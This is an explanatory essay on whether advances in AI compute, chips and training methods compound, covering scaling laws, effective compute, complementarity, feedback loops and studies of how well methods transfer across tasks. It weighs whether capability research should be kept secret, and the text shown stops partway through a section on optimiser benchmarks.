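# Whether advances in AI hardware and algorithms compound, and the case for keeping AI research secret

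## How AI systems improve and what publishing research involves

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have been improving because developers are spending more on computing power, chips are doing more work per dollar, and researchers are finding better ways to train the systems. Some people who fear that future systems will be dangerous argue that these gains build on one another, and that researchers who discover how to make AI more capable should therefore keep the discovery secret. To judge that argument, a reader needs to know something about how developers make an AI system, what makes the next one better, and what a competitor gains from a published result.

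### Training, compute and loss

The systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products are neural networks. A neural network is a very long formula containing adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. GPT-3, a language model that the American company OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training sets their values automatically. The developer's computers run examples through the formula, measure the error in the output, adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat with more examples. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares this procedure, called gradient descent, to finding the lowest point of a dark landscape by repeatedly letting a ball roll a little and stopping it. The developer also tests the finished network on examples held back from training, because a network can memorise its training examples and still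 fail on new ones.

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in enormous collections of web pages and books. Developers call this expensive stage pretraining. Although the task is narrow, it can teach a model to translate or write programs. For example, some web pages contain sentences followed by their translations, and a network that can translate predicts those pages better than one that cannot. Hanada describes how GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, gained some ability to translate French from such pages, although OpenAI never trained it for translation.

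Loss measures a network's prediction error, so lower is better. Before each token, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over the text. Some researchers call this cross-entropy and others call it log-perplexity. A network that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

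*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by Gwern, roughly describes how a language model's text improves as its loss, measured in bits per character, falls. Random guessing scores 8 bits. Matching the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers the loss to about 5, and correct spelling lowers it to 3 or 4. Near 2 bits, sentences start to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 the output sounds human for a few sentences at a time. People score about 0.7. The late gains are numerically tiny. A model that always picks the right pronoun for "Janelle" beats one that picks at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, although a reader notices a wrong pronoun at once.

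Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections to the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the largest known run as of July 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An ordinary laptop would need 30 million years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice Grok 4's figure, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* on the news site Transformer.

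### Scaling laws

Loss falls as compute grows, and it falls along a curve that researchers can fit in advance. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when the developer matches the size of the model to the budget, the loss L follows a power law in training compute C:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C₀ is a constant that depends on the details of the text. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of about 11 per cent. Halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute. Small reductions still matter, because loss is an average over tokens. By a formula that Hanada gives, a drop of 0.01 makes the actual text of a 1,000-token page about 22,000 times more probable under the model.

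The law became influential because it held over many orders of magnitude, which lets a developer forecast the result of a large run from small ones. For example, *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), a study of networks that imitate the pulses of biological neurons, fitted a curve to runs at four modest compute budgets and extended it to ten times the largest. The predicted loss was 2.74, and the actual loss was 2.76.

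The curve cannot fall to zero, because some of any text is unpredictable. The textbook form in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore includes a floor, L∞, in L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α. Nobody knows how high the floor is for real text. The word "law" is also somewhat too strong for these fits. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that the exponents are not necessarily universal and lack the centuries of precise experiment behind the laws of physics.

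A more serious limit is that the equation predicts a model's loss but not what the model will be able to do. In November 2026 OpenAI published years of internal loss figures in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On a held-out sample of the company's own code, GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that those abilities would appear at those values. A developer can therefore predict its next model's loss fairly well before training and still not know whether the model will be dangerous.

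### Where improvement comes from

The most obvious source of improvement in AI systems is increased spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Only part of that went into training, since Anthropic also uses the same chips to run experiments and answer customers' requests. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. Part of this growth comes from longer training runs, which Epoch AI estimates have increased in duration by a factor of about 1.4 each year.

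Better chips provide more computing power for the same money. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that Nvidia's H100 chip is about three times as good as its older A100. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. If You's ratio is right, about 8,000 H100s could have trained it in the same time.

A better training method can improve a model without extra compute. The standard example is Chinchilla, a language model described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022). Hoffmann and colleagues first trained more than 400 smaller models to find out how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between the size of the model and the amount of training text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any increase in compute into size, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow in equal proportion.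 To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on four times as much text as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters, using the same total compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests and, because it was smaller, also took less compute to run.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the earlier advice was wrong because it was based on early results from training runs that were still improving. Developers have since stopped holding to Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, too. They often train small models on far more text, accepting less efficient training to get a model that costs little to use.

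Better data works in a similar way. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) used a small, 125-million-parameter model to score training documents by how well it could predict them, then used the scores to discard some of them. Larger models trained on the rest did significantly better on later tasks.

Finally, developers improve a model after pretraining. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI further trained a model from the GPT-3.5 series on conversations that people had written, then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. More recent techniques train models to reason at length before they answer.

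A large share of recent progress may have come from this last stage, though how much is uncertain. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's published curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The curve may mislead, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during those years, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that its shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Still, OpenAI grants that reasoning at length drastically improves a model's abilities without lowering its loss, so measuring progress by loss alone will miss some of it. These techniques also take compute. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining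 to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of the budget to spend on reinforcement learning rose from about 20 per cent for a model of 50 million parameters to about 28 per cent for one of 680 million.

Money and chips increase the number of operations a developer can run, while methods and data reduce the number needed for a given result. Researchers often combine both effects into one quantity, called effective compute. The combined effect on cost can be large. Heim and Pilz report in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that training a network to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

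### What a developer can publish or withhold

A research result has several parts, and a developer can publish some and keep others secret. The smallest part is the idea. Chinchilla's main idea fits in one sentence: when you double a model's parameters, you should also double its training text. A rival can apply this immediately if it has its own chips, but can do very little with it otherwise.

A full paper adds the details that let others make an idea work with less trial and error. Kaplan and colleagues listed their data, batch sizes, optimiser and learning-rate schedule so that others could repeat the work. Companies still sometimes publish this way. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, presented the technical details of its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 as a contribution to transparent, science-driven development. OpenAI, by contrast, never disclosed even the number of parameters in GPT-4.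 Publishing the code as well saves other groups much of the engineering, though they must still pay for the training run.

Publishing trained weights removes that last expense. Whoever downloads them has the finished model and can alter it cheaply. LIMA, an experiment that Hanada describes, turned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA into a capable assistant with only 1,000 example conversations. Heim and Pilz stress that releasing weights is irreversible, since the developer cannot recall the copies. Companies that don't release weights usually keep them on their own servers and let customers send requests, which allows the company to monitor use and cut it off. OpenAI and Anthropic handle their main models this way, and OpenAI has cited the risk of misuse as a reason.

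A benchmark score shows rivals that something is possible, even though it contains no instructions. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who said the largest single piece of information anyone could make public about the atomic bomb was that it exists, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some 50%" of the way there. The percentage is a figure of speech, but developers do treat such numbers as valuable. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, leading laboratories usually guard their pretraining measurements as trade secrets. When OpenAI released its own, Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but he judged that the need for shared safety measures across the industry outweighed this.

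### Capability research and safety research

Proposals for secrecy rarely cover all AI research. They usually separate capability research, which mainly makes systems able to do more or to do the same with fewer resources, from safety research, which mainly makes systems easier to understand, direct or contain. Chinchilla is clearly capability research, and a tool for detecting when a model deceives its users is safety research. Researchers dispute where the line runs because one technique can serve both purposes. Hanada's lecture notes list RLHF under alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, but RLHF also helped turn GPT-3.5 into a product the public wanted to use.

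Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that saves a tenth of the compute and is deciding whether to publish it. It worries about the kind of systems Heim and Pilz describe, which could exploit weaknesses in computer security, help someone build a biological weapon or evade human control. On its own the saving looks minor, equal to about three and a half weeks of growth when training compute is growing fivefold a year. Other developers will combine the method with their own discoveries, newer chips and larger budgets, and may use it to build models that help find the next method. If gains build on one another like this, does each published advance bring dangerous systems closer by more than it would alone?

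## What it means for advances to compound

People who say that advances in AI compound may mean that the gains multiply. Chips that do twice the work per dollar, combined with methods that need a third of the compute, cut the cost of a model to a sixth. They may also mean that advances complement each other, as when a new method saves more on a large training run than on a small one. Or they may mean feedback, in which better models help researchers find the next improvement sooner. A laboratory deciding whether to publish a method that saves a tenth of the compute needs to know which of these is true, because the effect of publishing depends on it.

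### Multiplying

A developer's money goes through two conversions on its way to a better model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write these as one function inside another: price-performance turns dollars into operations, and algorithmic efficiency turns operations into performance. If better chips and better methods each act like a larger budget, the chain becomes a simple product:

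effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

Spending is in dollars and price-performance in FLOP per dollar. Algorithmic efficiency is a ratio, set to 1 in a base year. If today's methods need a third of the compute that the base year's methods needed to get the same result, algorithmic efficiency is 3, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Suppose spending grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, price-performance by 1.4 and algorithmic efficiency by 3 (these numbers are invented). Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2.5 × 1.4 × 3 = 10.5 a year.

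| Year | Spending | Price-performance | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 1.96 | 9 | 110 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 2.74 | 27 | about 1,160 |

After three years, effective compute is about 1,160 times its starting level, compared with 27 times from algorithms alone. This is steady exponential growth, because effective compute grows by a factor of 10.5 every year and doubles about every three and a half months. The yearly increase gets larger, from 9.5 times the starting level in the first year to more than 1,000 times in the third. Growth would accelerate only if the factor itself rose, say from 10.5 to 12 and then to 15. Under Kaplan and colleagues' power law, each year's growth reduces loss by the same 11 per cent.

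Saving a tenth of the compute multiplies effective compute by 1/0.9, or 1.11. When effective compute grows 10.5-fold a year, that is about 16 days of growth, so a developer that adopts the method reaches every later level of effective compute 16 days sooner. Other people's discoveries don't lengthen the 16 days, and faster growth from other sources shortens them. That is why the same saving brought those levels forward by three and a half weeks when the only growth in the calculation was a fivefold yearly rise in training compute. A bigger budget does make the saving worth more in dollars, since a tenth of a billion-dollar run is $100 million.

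*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, compares GPT-2 with a recent model called nanochat. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less. The essay suggests that the 600 is the product of four factors: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering tuned to the hardware and 8 from better data. All but the hardware figure are guesses made to fit the known total, so they show how advances could multiply but are not evidence that they do.

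Researchers could test whether two changes compound by training a model with neither, with each alone, and with both. If they compound, and one alone gives a 2-fold improvement and the other 3-fold, both together should give 6-fold.

### Complementing

Compute and a method complement each other when a larger budget increases the factor that the method saves. Let loss fall as C^−0.05 under an old method and as C^−0.06 under a new one, where C is the budget measured in units of the budget at which the two do equally well. To match what the new method achieves with C, the old method needs some larger budget C′:

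C′^−0.05 = C^−0.06, so C′ = C^1.2

The new method therefore multiplies effective compute by C′/C = C^0.2, which is about 4 when C is 1,000 and about 16 when C is 1,000,000. The two methods break even at C = 1, and below that the new one is worse. At C = 0.001 it needs four times as much compute as the old one, so a laboratory that tested it only on very small models would reject it.

Something similar seems to have happened when developers replaced LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds at a range of sizes and subtracted an estimate of the loss that no model can remove. The remaining loss fell as compute increased, with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers,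 so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage in compute efficiency by about 2.4.

Chinchilla's advice on dividing a compute budget between model size and training text also complements compute, though it doesn't simply change the exponent. Following it instead of Kaplan and colleagues' advice saves almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP but cuts the compute needed about sevenfold at 10²³, according to a formula from Gundlach and colleagues.

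A developer can test for complementarity by trying a method at several sizes. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one company does this. Before using a change in its main model, which applies 23 billion parameters to each token, Reflection AI tries it on a ladder of smaller ones, from about 300 million parameters to 6 billion. It fits a curve to the loss of its existing recipe across the ladder, and then calculates for each change:

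compute efficiency = compute the old recipe would need for the same loss ÷ compute the new recipe used

A saving of a tenth gives a ratio of 1.11, which the company would notice because it treats differences of less than 5 per cent as noise. A ratio that stays level up the ladder fits plain multiplication, while a rising ratio is a sign of complementarity.

Results from small models can still be misleading. Small models train on less text, so they may never have to repeat any, whereas Beam went through its code data 2.3 times on average. Reflection AI therefore cuts the data available to its small models in proportion, so that a method that needs fresh text doesn't look better than it would in a larger model. Even so, the company found little signal in models with fewer than half a billion parameters. The largest model in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments had 29 million parameters,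 so the exponents they found may not hold at the compute budgets that matter now.

Because hardware and algorithms complement each other, the value of a published method changes over time. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that offers a threefold gain today but would offer a hundredfold gain if researchers found it later, when training runs are larger. Larger compute budgets also help researchers recognise such methods. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate.

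### Feedback

In a feedback loop, the results of earlier research help with later research. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes such a loop in a world where AI systems do AI research. In that world, smarter or more numerous systems make more software progress, which in turn makes the systems smarter or more numerous.

Only feedback can make growth accelerate while the inputs stay the same. Under multiplication, effective compute grows because companies raise their budgets, manufacturers improve chips and researchers find new methods. If each factor grows at a steady rate, so does effective compute. Complementarity raises that rate but doesn't make it keep rising. In the example with the two exponents, using the new method with compute that grows 3.5-fold a year is equivalent to using the old method with compute that grows 3.5^1.2-fold, or about 4.5-fold, a year.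 That rate stays the same every year, and the growth stops if the budget stops growing.

A laboratory with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips might improve algorithmic efficiency threefold in one year. If the better models then take over some of the researchers' work, the improvement might be fourfold in the second year and sixfold in the third. Efficiency would rise 72-fold over the three years, compared with 27-fold if it had kept improving threefold a year. Under plain multiplication, a developer with 1.11 times its rival's effective compute keeps the same lead. With feedback, the lead can widen because the extra effective compute also provides better help with research.

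Feedback doesn't guarantee acceleration, however. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one may take more work than the last. Progress accelerates only if the help from better models grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. Otherwise, it may hold steady or slow down.

An accelerating trend is weak evidence of feedback, because AI companies have also been hiring people and buying chips. A fairer test would give similar research teams the same time and compute, let some use the newest model and others an older one, and compare how much each team improves a training method.

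### Savings that don't multiply

Some pairs of methods remove the same waste, so their gains do not multiply. Suppose 40 per cent of the text in a training set is repetition that teaches the model nothing. One method deletes the repeats before training, and another skips them during training. Either one alone cuts the compute needed from 100 units to 60, a factor of 1.67. Using both still takes 60 units, because once the first method has deleted the repeats, the second has nothing left to skip. If the gains multiplied, the combined factor would be 2.78 and training would take 36 units.

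Gundlach and colleagues found that multiplying separate gains can overstate the total. They replaced the newer components of a small modern Transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a fixed loss. Multiplying the results for four later changes to the Transformer predicted a combined saving of a factor of 3.55, but when the researchers reversed all four at once, the measured factor was only 1.33. For the whole move from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, multiplication predicted a factor of 21.7, and the measured factor was 7.9.

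This shortfall probably has a different cause from the repeated text. If two components removed the same waste, taking out one would do no harm, since the other would still do the job, and the method would make each look less useful than it is. Gundlach and colleagues found the opposite. They attribute this to the parts of a design suiting one another, so an old part does more harm in a modern network than it did in its original setting, like a Model T engine in a modern car. The size of the shortfall is also uncertain, because the figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many models, while individual training runs give 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction.

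Nobody can work out total progress by multiplying published savings. To deal with this, Reflection AI periodically combines many proposed changes and trains the next-largest model on its ladder with all of them, partly to find out early how they interact.

Other savings multiply only up to a limit. Engineers can raise utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run uses, but if it is already 50 per cent, they can at most double it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that much of this work only makes up for the difficulty of keeping ever larger clusters of chips busy. A commenter on the essay collected figures for selected large runs from 2019 to 2025, in which utilisation ranged from 30 to 55 per cent with no steady rise.

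### A method that needs a chip nobody has built

Suppose researchers discover how to train a model with 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. Existing chips do 4-bit arithmetic no faster than 8-bit, so the method alone saves nothing. A manufacturer then designs a chip that does 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast at the same price. The chip alone saves nothing either, because the old training methods fail at such low precision. Together, the method and the chip halve the cost of training, which is a gain of a factor of 2, while multiplying their separate effects would give only 1 × 1 = 1.

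This is the most extreme form of complementarity, and there is no correct way to divide the credit between the chip and the method. An analyst who credits the full doubling to each will calculate a fourfold gain instead of a twofold one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, may count some gains twice when he estimates the pace of algorithmic progress, though its author says they have no experience training language models. Pilz and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the whole chain from dollars to performance, which captures such advances without assigning them to either the chip or the method.

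Publishing the 4-bit method would change nothing at first. Once the chip went on sale, every developer that knew the method and could afford the chip would benefit immediately. A laboratory that judged the method by its current savings would badly underestimate the effect of publishing it.

### Why effective compute is a poor single number

The formula for effective compute assumes that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every budget. Epoch AI explains this with a graph of a model's capability against its training compute. A new method shifts the line to the left, and the formula works if the new line is parallel to the old one. If the new line is steeper, the distance between them depends on where you measure it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes the same assumption in its main estimate of algorithmic progress. Its appendix says that new methods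 may have changed the slope instead, but leaves measuring that effect to future work.

Gundlach and colleagues replace the single factor with a function of compute, f(C). If the old method uses a budget of C, the new one needs only C/f(C) to match it. For the two exponents in the earlier example, f(C) is C^(1/6), or about 3.2 when C is 1,000. The earlier factor was 4 because C then stood for the new method's budget, and when the lines aren't parallel, the factor depends on which method's budget C stands for.

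The choice of old method matters far more. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts. The algorithmic efficiency of the series grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at about 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. Most of the apparent progress comes from applying one old change in method, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, to ever larger budgets.

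The estimate of zero may be too low, because it assumes that mixture-of-experts saves a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites two studies in which the saving grew with compute. One estimated a sevenfold saving at 10²² FLOP, and the other a twentyfold saving at only 10²⁰ FLOP. But this would be another gain that depends on scale, and a single number still wouldn't show that dependence.

Some gains shrink as models grow. Forethought also cites a study in which discarding poor training data helped at small budgets and hurt at large ones. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of BERT, an earlier language model, for 3 per cent of its training compute. But Epoch AI notes that a developer whose largest run so far is 10²⁵ FLOP can't use distillation to get beyond what that run achieved. Multiplying the developer's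 budget by DistilBERT's thirtyfold saving would give a very large figure for effective compute that overstates what the developer could build.

A claim that methods have become ten times as efficient means little unless it names the old method, the budget and the measure of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that better training data has probably improved performance on benchmarks and in practical use much more than it has lowered the loss on a fixed body of text, so the same improvement can look large by one measure and small by another.

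## Whether a better deep-learning method helps on many tasks

A method that cuts a language model's compute by a tenth may save as much on a network that transcribes speech, or nothing at all. A laboratory deciding whether to publish would want to know which, because a method that works on many kinds of data is useful to more developers and can advance several kinds of AI system at once.

A method developed on one task transfers to another if it improves the results of a new network trained for the second task. Suppose translation researchers invent a new kind of layer. If a speech network trained from scratch with the layer beats the same network trained without it, the layer has transferred, even though the speech network uses nothing the translation network learned.

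Researchers also use the word "transfer" for reusing what a network has learned. In an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a developer takes a network of 11.7 million parameters trained on ImageNet, removes its last layer and trains a new one on 30 images from a different task. The resulting network gets 98.1 per cent of test images right, compared with 69.5 per cent when the reused part comes from a small network trained on a toy task. The gain comes largely from ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, so it is weak evidence about whether the network's design would help anyone training from scratch.

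A single model can also be good at many tasks without retraining. Gwern describes how GPT-3 could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams when a user put a few examples in the prompt. These abilities depended on the variety of its training text, so they don't show that the method would help on other kinds of data.

### Why one method can serve many kinds of data

A neural network works only on numbers, so the developer first turns the data into a sequence or grid of them. Each token of text becomes a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. A photograph is already a grid of brightness values, and a sound recording becomes a sequence of short slices, each represented by the strength of every pitch in it.

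The layers then multiply these numbers by the network's parameters and combine the results. The arithmetic is the same whatever the numbers stand for. At the end of the network, the developer adds an output suited to the task, such as a probability for each possible next token or each kind of animal, and a loss function that fits that output.

Training also works the same way for networks that do different tasks. The optimiser, the rule for how much to adjust each parameter, has no steps specific to text or images, so a better one could in principle speed up the training of any network.

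Differences between kinds of data can also stop a method from transferring. For example, neighbouring pixels in an image usually resemble each other, while a word may depend on another word a page earlier. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images before the Transformer, apply the same small filter at every position in the image. This works well because an edge or an ear looks much the same wherever it appears, but it is less useful for data without such local patterns.

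### The Transformer's spread

Researchers at Google introduced the Transformer in 2017 for machine translation. Its main operation, attention, calculates how relevant every token is to every other token, then gives each token an average of the others' vectors, weighted by relevance. This calculation ignores word order, so the designers added a code for each token's position. In the original network, an encoder read the source sentence and a decoder wrote the translation. OpenAI built its GPT models from the decoder alone, since a model that only continues a text has no separate source sentence to read.

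The difficulty with images was the amount of computation, because attention compares every token with every other. Treating each pixel of a 224 × 224 photograph as a token would take about 2.5 billion comparisons. Another group at Google designed the Vision Transformer (2020) to cut the photograph into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, which left 196 tokens and about 38,000 comparisons. They also dropped the decoder, because the output was a single label. Little else changed, but the network needed far more data. Trained on ImageNet alone, it did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks, and it overtook them only after pretraining on much larger collections.

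Adapting the Transformer to speech required changes inside the network. A recording is split into around a hundred slices per second, many more than it has words, and each sound depends heavily on its neighbours. Google's Conformer (2020) shortens the sequence before the first Transformer layer and adds a convolution to every layer to pick up local patterns.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, needed extensive design work specific to that task. DeepMind gave the network a table of related proteins from other species, because amino acids that change together during evolution are often close together in the folded protein. It also added a second table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, an operation on groups of three that helps keep the predicted distances consistent, and a new final stage that outputs coordinates.

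Attention therefore transferred to a very wide range of tasks, but some required more adaptation than others. Using it on images mainly required cutting each picture into pieces, while predicting protein shapes required several new components that the 2017 translation system didn't have.

### Image classifiers on new datasets

The Transformer is a single, famous success. To find out how often methods transfer, researchers have to try many of them on tasks their inventors did not have in mind. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested 16 convolutional designs on 12 image datasets other than ImageNet, including food, birds, cars and textures. The designs' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 71.6 to 80.8 per cent.

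Networks trained on ImageNet, with only the last layer retrained for each new dataset, showed a correlation of 0.99 between accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on the new datasets, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Fine-tuning, which retrains the whole network from its ImageNet starting point, gave a correlation of 0.96. Both figures reflect the quality of the design as well as what the network had learned from ImageNet.

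The researchers therefore also trained every design from scratch on each new dataset, and the correlation fell to 0.55. It was only 0.29 on the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images, too weak to distinguish from chance, but 0.86 on the five larger ones. So designs that did better on ImageNet usually did better on other photographs too, if there were enough to train on.

In the same study, certain training settings, including two that discourage overconfidence and memorisation, slightly improved accuracy on ImageNet but lowered it on the new datasets when only the last layer was retrained. The drop was about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 designs.

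Researchers had collected the images in all 12 datasets from the web, as they had for ImageNet. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) repeated the fine-tuning test on six datasets that specialists had assembled for practical purposes. They tested 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from about 57 to 83 per cent. Among networks above 70 per cent, they measured how much the score on each task rose for every additional point on ImageNet.

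| Task | Points gained per ImageNet point |
| --- | --- |
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 0.29 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.05 |
| Diagnosing cassava leaf disease | 0.02 |
| Grading eye disease caused by diabetes | 0.01 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.00 |

The satellite result is weak evidence because nearly every network scored above 98.5 per cent and had almost no room to improve. The eye-disease result is stronger evidence because better scores were possible. The researchers could raise them by using larger images, more training data and augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each picture. Yet networks with quite different ImageNet accuracy did about equally well, so the newer designs didn't improve the results.

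Fang and colleagues tested several explanations for why their results differed from those of Kornblith and colleagues. They found the strong correlation again when they used their own procedure on one of the earlier study's datasets, so a fault in the procedure is unlikely. Neither the number of images nor the number of categories explained the difference. They suspect it depends on how closely the images resemble those on the web. However, all their networks were first trained on ImageNet, so they can't fully determine whether the networks' designs or the knowledge learned from ImageNet transferred poorly.

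The same limit applies to two more recent studies. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) compared 46 trained vision transformers on ecology tasks and found that ImageNet accuracy explained only 34 per cent of the variation in their results. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 ways of training a network without labels. DINO beat MoCo on ImageNet photographs by 75.1 per cent to 74.4, but MoCo won on sketches of the same objects by 26.1 to 19.2. The study did not retrain the networks on sketches, so the result shows which trained network performs better on unfamiliar pictures, not which method would be better for building a sketch classifier.

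### Changes to the Transformer

By 2021 researchers had proposed many improvements to the Transformer, but the main language models used few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tried to find out why. They rebuilt more than 40 variants in one codebase, starting from a Transformer with 223 million parameters. They pretrained each variant on web text and then fine-tuned it to understand language, summarise news and answer factual questions. They also trained each one from scratch to translate English into German. With few exceptions, they kept the optimiser and other settings the same, and they matched each variant to the original in either approximate parameter count or approximate compute.

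Most of the changes made no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly minor changes, changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes that came from the codebase the researchers were using. One minor change, SwiGLU, uses a different formula inside each layer. It lowered the pretraining loss from 1.838 to 1.789, raised the language-understanding score from 71.7 to 76.0 and slightly improved translation. Like SwiGLU, most of the changes that helped did so on several tasks. One exception was transparent attention, which adds extra connections between layers. It raised the translation score slightly, from 26.6 to 26.8, but cut the language-understanding score to 54.3.

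To see whether a method that failed this test just needed different settings, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one such method, the Universal Transformer. This reduced its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. They also asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues ran a similar test on 19 mostly newer changes in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They used models with 1.2 billion parameters and compared average scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They also trained the unmodified model three times with different random starts to measure how much scores vary by chance. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold, there is about a 62 per cent chance that at least one useless change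 will appear to work (1 − 0.95¹⁹), so they set a much stricter threshold.

Two changes passed, with gains of 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points, and five made the smaller model clearly worse. Zhao and colleagues then trained models with 3 billion parameters. The model with HybridNorm, one of the two changes that had passed, failed to train in all three attempts.

Their results are more encouraging than their title suggests, however. At 3 billion parameters, they also tested seven changes that had beaten the unmodified model at the smaller size, most of them by too little to pass the strict threshold. All seven beat the unmodified model again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The researchers had trained the larger unmodified model only once, so an unlucky run could have made all seven changes look better than they are, but even the smallest gain was about four times the usual variation between runs at the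 smaller size. Several changes that seemed to do nothing may therefore have small, real benefits that the first test couldn't detect. Others might work with settings chosen for each one, which Zhao and colleagues deliberately didn't try.

They also found that a method can nearly match the unmodified model on loss and still do much worse on tasks, so comparing methods by loss alone can mislead. A model with sigmoid attention, which changes how the network weighs tokens against each other, had a loss only 2.4 per cent higher than the unmodified model's, but its average test score was 16 points lower.

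### Better training algorithms

If any kind of method transfers easily, it should be the optimiser, since it works the same way on every network. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition to test this. Ten teams submitted 18 training algorithms, which had to reach a set level of performance as quickly as possible on eight tasks using the same hardware. Teams could adapt an algorithm to a particular task only by choosing how many examples it processed at a time. In the main contest, the organisers gave every algorithm the same small number of attempts to find good settings.

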